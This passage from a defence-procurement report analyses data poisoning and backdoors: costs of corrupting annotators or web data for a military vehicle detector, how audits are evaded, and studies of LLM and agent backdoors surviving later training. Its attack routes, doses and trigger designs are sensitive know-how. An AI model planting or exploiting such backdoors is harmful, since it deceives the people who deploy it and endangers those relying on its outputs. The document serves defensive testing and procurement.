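Software can check every image for a suspicious label. Dey and Islam compared each picture with the average picture of each class, using features from a public network that had not been trained on the labels under review. They then deleted pictures that fitted another class better and retrained the model. When the attack caused the model to classify trucks as deer, deleting 6% of the data reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. When it caused the model to classify dogs as cats, deleting a similar amount reduced the rate from 94.7% to 24.3%. A clean model classifies dogs as cats 6.1% of the time.

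The rare vehicle may be more like the dogs, since military vehicles often resemble one another. The check also depends heavily on the choice of features. It did little better than chance for dogs and cats when it used features from the model trained on the poisoned labels.

An attacker who knew about the audit could avoid it by flipping only labels that looked plausible, and the audit then caught 1.4% of the flips. But this restriction also weakened the attack. In tests on dogs and cats where the attacker evaded one of two audits and the defender deleted 5% of the data, the attack succeeded 14% to 24% of the time. The deletions accounted for only four or five percentage points of the drop in the success rate. Dey and Islam caution that a better attacker could do more damage, because their attacker didn't redesign the attack around the restriction.

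#### Split permissions

Requiring a second administrator to approve every change raises the number of people an attacker must control from one to two, which is still below the number of annotators needed. Removing administrators' ability to overwrite labels gives more protection, because the attacker must then recruit annotators. If the contractor needs to correct labels, it can send them to new, randomly chosen annotators instead.

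The same principle applies to preference data. In the data set Rando and Tramèr used, a single annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers, but they note that these tasks could be split between two annotators. The person who inserts the secret word then couldn't also reward the harmful answer, so the attack would need at least two people whom the contractor happens to pair.

#### Vetting

Vetting contractors makes it meaningful to count the people an attacker must control, although it doesn't change how many votes the attacker needs. On an open platform, one person with 20 accounts could supply all the dishonest labels needed to defeat triple labelling. Background checks and in-person work make that much harder.

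Clearance requirements may also shrink the workforce, which gives each annotator control over a larger share of the labels. With 100 annotators instead of 200, the attacker needs three people rather than five, or 10 rather than 20 with triple labelling. A smaller cleared workforce is still probably safer than an anonymous one, but the contractor should recalculate how many people an attacker needs whenever staffing changes.

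Each extra recruit also increases the chance that someone reports the attacker. If each person approached has an independent 10% chance of reporting the attacker, the chance of recruiting five people without being reported is 59%, but the chance of recruiting 20 is only 12%. For a well-funded government, that risk could matter more than the bribes. The risk disappears if the attacker can get its own people hired, so the office should also ask how the contractor and its subcontractors recruit.

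### The missing price

Souly and colleagues say that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that this has been studied less than poisoning the web. Jha and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues measure how many labels an attack requires. We can't convert that number into money without knowing what it takes to recruit someone who controls the labels, so the bribes and reporting rates above are placeholders.

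Counterintelligence staff who have investigated insider cases are better placed to estimate those figures than machine-learning researchers. Even they may struggle to price an annotator, since people may betray an employer out of ideology, resentment or fear as well as for money. The number of people is easier to establish. The contractor can work it out from its assignment records and its list of who can change labels, and the office can check both.

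## Judging base models and outside data a program did not collect

The program office can count the contractor's annotators and see who has permission to edit a label. It can't make similar checks on how the base model was trained, because it receives only the finished parameters. The office knows the developer trained the model on 400 million scraped pairs, but if the developer won't say where they came from, the office can't estimate the inclusion probability or the supply cost. A vendor may also withhold the total, in which case the office can't convert a number of poisoned examples into a fraction of the training data.

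The contractor will train the base model further on its own images. If this training reliably removed backdoors, the vendor's data would matter much less, so the office needs to know how well backdoors survive it.

### Outside models and data in military use

*The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI systems, had more than 1.7 million users within nine months of its launch in December 2025. In late August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. Both are accredited to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. That accreditation covers how user input is protected, so it is not evidence that the models' training data was clean.

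ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* notes, in discussing GenAI.mil, that commercial language models learn partly from public text. It also reports that 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor a language model of any size. That claim goes beyond the evidence, since the largest model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters.

The Pentagon also plans to let vendors train military versions of their models on classified data, MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, citing a US defence official. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the vendor's model would be trained in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials plan to test this first on unclassified data, such as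 commercial satellite images. These precautions help prevent leaks, but the copy would still contain whatever the original model learned from the web, including any backdoor.

Outside data also enters systems that advise commanders. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) note in *The Data Is the Target* that the US military uses one such system, the Maven Smart System, in targeting decisions. According to the part of the article that Homeland Security Newswire reprinted, these systems generally work better with more data, so militaries have a reason to mix their own intelligence with commercial and open-source information. A program office usually can't trace a picture from a public website to the sensor that took it, as it can with an image from a government satellite.

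### False data fed to a working system

Bresnick and Probasco describe how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship. An AI system with access to intercepted signals and open-source data had led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Bresnick and Probasco don't report that anyone had poisoned the system's training data or planted false information of any kind.

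Planting a false shipping record for the system to read would still not have been training-data poisoning. A false record affects only the answers that draw on it, and deleting it fixes the problem, whereas deleting training data doesn't remove a fault the model has already learned from it. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working, is also not training-data poisoning. A poisoning budget doesn't measure resistance to either attack.

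The two problems can combine, since a backdoor attacker may deliver the trigger in a document the system reads. If an adversary plants a false report in an intelligence feed, the report is at first only a bad input to the model, but it becomes poisoned training data if a vendor later trains on the archive. The office should therefore ask whether data collected during operations will be used to retrain the system.

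### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers first train a language model on mostly scraped text, a stage called pretraining. In alignment training, the model then learns from example answers and preference data. An attacker who can only change web content poisons the pretraining data and needs the backdoor to survive all later training.

#### Poison in the pretraining data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave the models clean alignment training. They tested four attacks separately, and three had a measurable effect afterwards:

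- A trigger that produced gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' answers were indistinguishable from those of clean models.
- A trigger that made the model repeat its private instructions also survived, and worked better on larger models.
- Biased comparisons, such as a preference for one printer brand over another, survived too. This attack had no trigger and could affect any user who asked about the subject.

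The attack that failed used a trigger meant to make the model obey harmful requests. By the researchers' measure, poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, though the trigger often made the poisoned models' answers incoherent. Alignment training had removed the behaviour the attacker wanted but not every effect of the trigger.

For the gibberish attack, the researchers also tried smaller doses and found a clear effect at 0.001% of the tokens and above. The models trained on only about 5% of the text that the full versions would have used, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a much longer training run.

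Hu and colleagues put the software agents described earlier through a longer series of later training stages. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models for five passes over about 144,000 clean examples, followed by preference training and practice on command-line tasks. The trigger was a file path containing the name of an AI company. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produced the attacker's command, averaged over three seeds.

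| Model parameters | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | After practice on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Training on clean examples made the backdoor more effective because it taught the models the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Before that training, the models rarely carried out the attacker's command, so a buyer who tested only the base model might have found little wrong with it.

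Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look stronger than allowing one. A single try succeeded 50.9% of the time on the largest finished model. Success also depended on the type of trigger. A string of rare characters hidden in a routine request worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with 32 tries.

#### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). According to Souly and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned a Claude model to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour, and both survived standard safety training. They survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Zhang and colleagues object that the attackers in that study could fine-tune the model on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. The study therefore doesn't estimate how many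 poisoned web pages an attacker would need to get the same result.

A backdoor can also survive training on an unrelated task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor triggered by the length of the input made the model reveal its private instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news stories, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had a backdoor.

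Souly and colleagues' results are more encouraging. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. They also trained models on German questions with English answers to try to remove the backdoor that switched a model from English to German. This brought the success rate close to zero in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Training on 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had been poisoned with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000.

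The researchers could choose corrections that taught the model the opposite of the backdoor because they knew what it did. A buyer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't do that. With ordinary clean text, the backdoors in the Pythia models faded roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size took much more training than the last. The speed also depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, even though all the backdoors worked almost perfectly at the start.

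Just after poisoning, the Pythia models sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Continued clean training also quickly reduced these false activations, but the real trigger still worked much of the time. This helps an attacker, because a tester would be less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

#### Removing an unknown backdoor

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the unknown trigger began to set off the defender's backdoor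 instead. After the retraining step, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

Those are good odds for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger, but the researchers planted every original backdoor by fine-tuning, and the method may work less well on one learned in pretraining. An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, planting the defender's backdoor erased only 36% of them, though retraining the model to ignore that backdoor's trigger still removed 19 of 21.

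#### Why the findings conflict

The results differ partly because the later training differed. Later training removed planted behaviour best when it contradicted that behaviour directly, as the English answers to German questions did. The alignment training in Zhang and colleagues' study included safe answers to harmful requests, which may be why the backdoor for harmful requests failed while the others persisted. Ordinary clean data, which lacks the trigger, does less to counteract a backdoor.

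Model size may matter too. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived better in larger models, and Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues found the same. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear trend with size for only one of their attacks. None of the experiments cited here tested pretraining poison in a model as large as the largest commercial ones.

The vehicle detector's contractor will train on 100,000 images, almost none of which show the attacker's panel. This training is more like the ordinary clean training in these studies than like targeted correction. The studies all used language models, so their rates don't apply to an image detector, but the office shouldn't assume that adaptation will remove a backdoor.

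### Adding persistence to the budget

An attacker who poisons the base model's data needs the backdoor to work in the finished detector. The budget therefore depends on two different counts. Let *k*₁ be the minimum successful count when the tester checks the base model immediately after poisoning, and let *k*₂ be the minimum when the tester checks the detector after the contractor has adapted it. The supply cost should use *k*₂:

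*F* + *c* × *k*₂ / *q*.

Suppose *k*₁ is 100 images and adaptation weakens the backdoor, so that *k*₂ is 400. An attacker who plants new images on the web must then plant four times as many. An attacker who buys expired domains may be unable to succeed at all, because by the earlier estimate such domains hold only 142 images of the rare vehicle, which is enough for *k*₁ but not for *k*₂.

Published results don't establish how large the gap usually is. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the gibberish attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, which puts *k*₁ between about 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect after alignment training at 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, and the next lower dose they tried was a tenth of that, which puts *k*₂ between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. The ranges overlap, so alignment training may have raised the number of poisoned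 tokens needed severalfold or not at all. The studies also used different kinds of documents and different tests of success.

The count can even fall after adaptation. It probably would have for Hu and colleagues' agents, which obeyed the trigger far more often after clean training taught them to issue commands. The office should therefore have the tester measure *k*₂ directly instead of adding a safety margin to *k*₁.

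Retraining the base model on 400 million pairs for each dose would be too expensive for most programs. If the vendor supplies the parameters, the tester can instead train the finished base model a little longer on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs, then run the contractor's adaptation. This only approximates full retraining. Poison added at the end has had no time to fade, which makes the attack look easier, but developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which has the opposite effect. In Souly and colleagues' Llama runs with a falling learning rate, poison at the end had little effect. The tester should try more than one learning rate and report the lowest *k*₂.

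### Evidence to request from a vendor

A vendor's general assurance that its data is clean doesn't help the office calculate anything. The table lists records that would.

| Request | How the office can use it |
|---|---|
| Total training examples, and the number about the program's subject | Convert a count into a fraction, and see how much clean data an attacker would have to outweigh |
| A list of sources, with the share of data from each | Identify the routes open to an attacker and price each one |
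| The date of collection for each source | Check whether web domains had changed hands before the download |
| Hashes of the files, and proof that the software checked them | Rule out images replaced after someone calculated the hashes |
| The number of items entering and leaving each filter, by source | Estimate the inclusion probability |
| Each later stage of training, with the type and amount of data | Judge whether a backdoor from pretraining might have survived |
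| The name of any earlier model the vendor started from | Put the same questions to that model's developer |
| Results of the vendor's own poisoning tests | Obtain an upper bound on the attacker's budget |

A filter that removes 90% of web pages may remove far less than 90% of the poison, because an attacker can write fluent text and place it on respectable sites. The office should therefore ask what share of deliberately planted items got through. Even a good filter may not be enough when the attack needs few examples. If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and needs 250 to get through, the filter must catch more than 97.5% of them to stop the attack. Hu and colleagues make the same point, and add that some of their poisoned documents read like ordinary technical notes, which gave a filter little to detect.

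If a vendor refuses to share its source list for commercial reasons, an independent assessor could examine the list under a confidentiality agreement and answer specific questions, such as how many captions name the rare vehicle and which websites they came from. If the vendor refuses that too, the office should record the supply cost for this route as unknown, because using a figure from another data set would give a false impression of precision.

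#### Harmless backdoors as a test

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs, at several doses, and check which still work at the end. A vendor could choose 20 rare strings, each meant to produce a different harmless phrase, and plant four of them at each of five doses between 50 and 5,000 documents. A single training run would then give a dose-response curve, which the vendor could measure after each later stage.

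The test puts all 20 backdoors in one run, so it doesn't show how much the results would differ in another run. It could also make the model look easier to poison than it is. The backdoors may protect one another, as Huang and colleagues' results with several backdoors suggest, and a harmless phrase may be easier to learn than a harmful action.

The wording of the planted documents can bias the result in the other direction. When Hu and colleagues used sample conversations demonstrating the backdoor, the file-path trigger worked on the largest model for 3.2% of prompts. When they used documents that described the rule in ordinary prose, it worked for 92.7% at the same dose. A vendor that tested only sample conversations would have concluded that its model was highly resistant. The office should ask to see the planted documents as well as the curve.

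This test has to be part of the vendor's training run, so it can't assess a model that already exists. For the current model, the office has only the vendor's records, the approximate test with extra training, and whatever it can learn by inspecting the model itself.

### Scanning the finished model

Backdoor scanners look for signs of a backdoor in a model without using its training data. Some search for an input that changes the model's answers in a suspicious way. Others compare the model's internal calculations with those of models known to be clean or poisoned. Many of these methods need the model's parameters, which a vendor may not release if it offers the model only as an online service.

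A scan changes the estimated chance that this particular model contains a backdoor. Suppose the office puts that chance at 2%, and a scanner detects 80% of backdoors and correctly clears 95% of clean models (all invented figures). If the scanner finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.4%.

If the scanner detects just 30% of the backdoors a real attacker would plant, the chance falls only to about 1.5%. A detection rate this low is plausible because some tools in the TrojAI program became much less reliable on weaker backdoors.

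A clean scan can partly make up for missing records about the current model. It can't replace a dose-response test, because it doesn't measure how many poisoned examples an attacker would need. The vendor could also build its next version from the same sources, which would have the same weaknesses, so the office would have to scan that version too.

Triggers made of ordinary material are especially hard to find with scanners that search for odd inputs. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked just as well with paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a fixed string. A painted panel that resembles normal military markings might be equally hard to find.

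Looking inside the model may help. Huang and colleagues examined which words a model's internal layers were promoting, and found traces of the trigger even after retraining had restored normal behaviour. But they calibrated their tool with examples of the backdoor and of the retraining, which a buyer wouldn't have. Such traces could also lead a tester to reject a model that now behaves normally and is harmless.

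If the office can't tell from the vendor's records or a scan whether a model has a backdoor, it can still limit the damage one could do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and requiring a person to approve dangerous ones. Those checks wouldn't catch a vehicle detector that misses a target, because it issues no command. The office could instead compare its results with those of a second detector, built from another developer's base model, and flag images on which the two disagree. This works only if the two base models don't share a backdoor, which is another reason to ask both developers for their source lists.

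## Writing a poisoning requirement into acceptance

The program office will have to choose how many poisoned examples a system must withstand. The main official guidance on AI data and the US laws on military AI security tell buyers and contractors to guard their training data, but they don't set a number.

### What the official documents require

The most detailed advice comes from NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is guidance rather than regulation, and program offices in those three allied countries can cite the same text. Four of its recommendations bear directly on the vehicle detector:

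- Keep a record of where the data came from that nobody can secretly alter, and have each person who changes the data sign the change.
- Check the hash of each file during download and discard files that don't match.
- Ask suppliers of data and models to certify that their products are free from known compromised data.
- Verify and validate a model again whenever new data or user feedback goes into it.

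Signed changes would let the office establish how many people an attacker must control. The certificate is much less useful, because a vendor could honestly sign it without ever having looked for poisoned data. NSA and its partners also say suppliers should ideally provide test results showing how well their filters work, which would help the office estimate the inclusion probability.

The guidance does contain figures, including attack costs of $60 and $1,000 and an estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. These come from research by Carlini and colleagues and describe what attackers could do, so a buyer can't work out from them what to require.

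One recommendation from NSA and its partners could mislead a buyer worried about backdoors. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. That may work against false claims that the clean data contradict, but extra clean data did little to dilute the backdoors in the language-model experiments. The agencies also suggest that an abrupt change in performance points to an attack and a gradual one to ordinary changes in the input, but a backdoor would cause neither kind of change until its trigger appeared.

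NSA has also issued joint guidance on the whole AI supply chain. According to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, the guidance covers poisoning as a risk to data and hidden backdoors as a risk to models.

#### US defence law

Congress sets US defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The provision closest to a poisoning requirement is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law in December 2025. It orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that covers insider threats and data poisoning in the supply chain, then apply it to contractors through the defence purchasing rules or similar action. The implementation plan must include metrics of the framework's effectiveness. Congress didn't specify these metrics, but they could include a minimum poison count.

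The same section requires security measures to be proportionate to the risk, and the Secretary must weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. An office that demanded hundreds of training runs for a minor system would probably struggle to justify them. The section applies to companies that have an agreement with the Defense Department and doesn't mention subcontractors, so the office should name the labelling subcontractors in its own contract.

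*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI, including standards for testing. The section's list of threats includes model tampering and supply chain attacks but doesn't name data poisoning. Before drafting a clause, the office should check the current policy and purchasing rules, since either may add requirements.

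The act for fiscal 2027 was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its version on July 22. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version the week before. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), negotiators were working on a compromise, and a vote was unlikely before December.

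The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the text a House subcommittee released in May, would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities but would not set a poisoning limit. It would also direct the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, with new requirements for testing and rapid revalidation. The Senate committee's version would standardize the Risk Management Framework, a process for managing cybersecurity risks, across the military services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

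The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "secure-by-design, robust and resilient AI systems" in national security, according to ExecutiveGov, but that wording includes no quantity a tester could check.

### Why a percentage alone makes a bad clause

The obvious quantity is a percentage. Suppose the office writes: "No more than 0.1% of the training data may be poisoned." For the 400 million pairs behind the base model, that would allow

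0.001 × 400,000,000 = 400,000 poisoned pairs.

In their experiment with scraped images, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images for each target, so the clause would permit 400 times the number that succeeded. The office also couldn't enforce the clause, because nobody can count poisoned images they can't recognise.

Turning the limit into a resistance requirement creates the opposite problem. If the detector must withstand an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, the vendor has to show that 400,000 poisoned pairs would do no harm, which is probably impossible. For the contractor's labelled images, the same percentage means 100 images if it applies to the whole set, but only two if it applies to just the rare class.

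A backdoor requirement should therefore give a separate count for each source of data, with the size of the data set beside it.

### The vehicle detector's routes in one table

To choose those counts, the office needs to compare the routes an attacker could take. The table below uses the earlier invented figures for bribes and staffing, with three labels per image and administrators who can overwrite labels. Suppose the tester also repeated the poisoning test, changing only labels, and 50 wrong labels were again enough. Suppose also that a backdoor in the base model needs 400 poisoned images to survive the contractor's training. An attacker can set up a website for $1,000 and publish images on it for 50 cents each, and 5% of the images reach the training set.

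The last column shows how strong the evidence for each figure is. A proved figure holds against every attack the proof covers, a measured figure comes from poisoning a copy of the model, and an estimated figure is based on assumptions or other people's data.

| Route | Required count | Who can change the data | Inclusion probability | Supply cost | Checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
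| Annotators falsify labels | 50 labels | 20 of the 200 annotators | 18% | $200,000 | Random assignment, three labels per image | Count measured, cost estimated |
| An administrator overwrites labels | 50 labels | One administrator | Nearly 100% | $100,000 | None | Count measured, cost estimated |
| An outsider publishes new images | 400 images | Anyone | 5% | $5,000 | The vendor's filters | Estimated |
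| An outsider buys expired domains | 400 images | Anyone | Nearly 100% if bought before the download | Only about 142 suitable images for sale | No hash check | Estimated |
| An adversary paints its own vehicles | Unknown | The adversary's army | Unknown | Unknown | None | None |

The 18% in the first row is the chance that a false label wins the vote. That happens only if at least one of the image's other two annotators is also dishonest. With 19 other dishonest people among the remaining 199, the chance is

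1 − (180/199 × 179/198) ≈ 18%.

None of the figures is proved. A vote among detectors trained on different annotators' work would give the first row a proved figure, but in the earlier example that guarantee covered only six dishonest annotators, fewer than the row's current estimate.

The last row comes from an example that ExecutiveGov attributes to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an adversary changes how its vehicles look in training images. An army could paint the panel on ordinary trucks and leave them where satellites will photograph them. Honest annotators would correctly label them as trucks, and the detector might learn that a vehicle with the panel doesn't belong to the rare class. The adversary would need no access to the contractor. The existing test doesn't cover this attack, so the office would need a second specification and a second measurement.

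#### Why the weakest route governs

The three priced routes cost about $102,000 on average. That average is useless for judging security because an attacker can choose the $5,000 route.

Even the cheapest single route can overstate the attacker's cost, because attackers can combine routes. Expired domains supply only 142 images, which is too few, but an attacker who bought all of those domains would need only 258 more images from new web pages. At an inclusion probability of 5%, the attacker would have to publish 5,160 images, which costs $2,580 plus $1,000 for the website. The total is about $3,600 plus the price of the domains, assuming both kinds of image are equally effective.

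The office can add these counts because both kinds of image enter the base model's training data. It can't add poisoned web images to falsified labels, since they enter at different stages of training. Only a test could show whether 200 poisoned web images and 25 falsified labels would together be enough.

#### Whether money matters to a state

A government could pay any sum in the table, so the office shouldn't assume any route is too expensive for one. The costs are still useful for ranking the routes and seeing which safeguard would help most. The next table compares some options.

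| Change to the program | New web images | Administrator | Annotators | Cheapest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Administrators can't overwrite labels | $5,000 | Closed | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| The vendor accepts a web image only if five sites carry it | $25,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $25,000 |
| The base model uses only images from vetted suppliers | Closed to outsiders | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
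| Vetted suppliers, and administrators can't overwrite labels | Closed to outsiders | Closed | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Restricting the administrators alone leaves the cheapest route at $5,000, so the office should deal with the base model first.

The five-site rule is a version of a recommendation by NSA and its partners to trust a web image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different sites. It multiplies this attacker's costs by five if the inclusion probability stays the same. It would also discard honest pictures that appear only once, perhaps including many pictures of a rare vehicle. Vetted suppliers have employees whom an attacker could bribe, so the office would have to add a row for them.

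The web route would remain the cheapest even if it cost 19 times the estimate, so the ranking doesn't depend on precise prices. Ranking the routes by the number of insiders they need, which probably matters more to a state than money, gives the same order. The web route needs none, the administrator route one and the annotator route 20.

### A sample requirement

The clause below states the requirement in counts and people, and leaves prices to the office's own analysis. Its figures are illustrative.

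| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Attack | An attacker alters images of the rare class and their annotations so that the detector misses rare-class vehicles carrying a painted panel. The attacker knows the detector's design and base model but can't alter the training software. The attack succeeds if the detector misses at least 90% of these vehicles, an unpoisoned control misses at most 15%, and clean accuracy stays within one percentage point of the control's, both overall and for the rare class. |
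| Minimum count, labelled data | With 25 altered images in a set of 100,000, of which 2,000 show the rare class, each attack the tester tries shall fail in ten training runs out of ten. |
| Minimum count, base model | Each attack shall also fail when the tester trains the base model further on data containing 200 poisoned pairs and then repeats the contractor's adaptation. |
| People | Any group of fewer than ten people shall have less than a 1% chance of changing more than 25 rare-class annotations without detection. Several accounts under one person's control count as one person. |
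| Evidence | A tester independent of the contractor shall choose at least three attacks and report every run, including the controls. The contractor shall supply each annotator's signed labels and the base model developer's list of sources, collection dates and filter results. |
| New tests | The contractor shall tell the office before it makes any change on the retest list. It shall not deliver the changed detector until the tester has repeated the required work. |

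The number of wrong labels and the number of dishonest annotators depend on each other. With three labels per image, nine dishonest annotators would produce about 11 wrong labels on average. A detector that withstands 25 wrong labels therefore has a reasonable margin in case the random assignment favors the attacker.

The contractor would fail the people requirement as long as one administrator, or two acting together, could overwrite labels. If the contractor sends disputed images to new annotators instead, the office can recount the signed votes. The office could also detect that an engineer had altered the vote-counting software, because the recount wouldn't match the training set.

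If an attack fails in all ten runs, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success at that dose is 26%. For three attacks on the labelled data, the office would pay for 30 poisoned runs and perhaps three controls, or $16,500 at $500 per run. The base model tests would cost extra. If the office wanted an upper bound of 10%, it would need 29 runs for each attack.

The 90% threshold may be too lenient, since the detectors trained with 25 altered images in the earlier invented results would pass despite missing an average of 24% of vehicles with the panel. The office could require the detector to miss no more than 15%, but would then have to lower the count to 10 altered images, the highest number at which the detector met that limit. Nine dishonest annotators could exceed 10 wrong labels about half the time, so the contractor would also need tighter labelling controls, such as a trusted reviewer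 for every disagreement.

#### Stopping the contractor from tuning to the test

A contractor that knows exactly what the panel looks like can easily pass by adding a few hundred correctly annotated pictures of rare-class vehicles with that panel. These would outweigh the tester's poisoned images but would not protect the detector against a panel of another colour.

The contract should therefore give only a range of sizes, colours and positions, and the tester should choose the panel after the contractor has delivered its data and training software. A contractor that prepared for the whole range would make the detector more resistant to the attacks the office cares about. The tester should also keep at least one attack method secret and train with the delivered software rather than accept models the contractor trained for the test.

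#### Handling secret sources and results

Some sources will remain hidden because they are classified or because a vendor considers them a trade secret. An independent assessor can examine a vendor's list, and one with a clearance can do the same for classified sources. If nobody outside the vendor may examine a source, the office should treat it as the weakest route until someone provides evidence, because leaving it out of the table would reward the vendor for withholding information.

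The test results also need protection, since an attacker who reads that the detector fails at 50 images learns how many to aim for. The office can put the counts and the panel's description in a restricted annex, while the main contract states only that the detector must pass the tests in the annex.

### When to test again

Validating the model every time new data arrives, as advised, would cost the office at least $16,500 per delivery of images if it repeated all its poisoning tests. The office can instead use the retest list to specify which tests each kind of change requires.

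| Event | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| The contractor replaces or adds more than 5% of the labelled images, or adds any rare-class images from a new source | Ten runs with 25 altered images, using the attack that came closest to succeeding, plus new controls |
| The contractor changes its training settings or retrains more layers of the base model | All tests on the labelled data and the base model |
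| The contractor adopts a new base model, or a new version of the old one | All tests, and a new estimate for every route |
| The contractor hires a labelling subcontractor, loses a tenth of its annotators or changes who can edit labels | A new calculation of how many people an attacker needs, with no training runs |
| Researchers publish an attack that needs far fewer images against a similar detector | Ten runs with the new attack |
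| The contractor begins training on images collected by the detector in use | All tests, and a new row in the table of routes |

The dose stays at 25 images when the data set grows, because a larger set may not make a backdoor harder to plant. A change in training settings requires a full retest because it can change the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs severalfold, as changing the learning rate did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

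Staff changes can matter as much as new data. If the contractor's workforce fell from 200 annotators to 100, eight dishonest annotators would produce about 33 wrong labels on average. The contractor would no longer meet the ten-person requirement, even though neither the detector nor its training data had changed.

Prices change too, as they did between the two versions of Carlini and colleagues' paper. The clause contains no prices, so the office can update its cost table every year without amending the contract.

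The House bill for fiscal 2027 could add triggers from outside the program. Under the House Armed Services Committee's text, a designated Pentagon official would receive reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities and could coordinate retesting or deployment restrictions in response to serious ones. If a problem called for a department-wide response, someone would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before operational use of the system continued.

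The bill defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a backdoor needing only a few images might qualify. It would also protect employees of contractors and subcontractors who report one in good faith, which could encourage an annotator to speak up about suspicious labels. Whether an offer of a bribe would count is less clear, since the definition covers weaknesses in AI systems and their components. Without waiting for Congress to settle this, the office can require the contractor to report any attempt to buy access to the labels, and treat each report as a reason to recount the votes and retest the detector.
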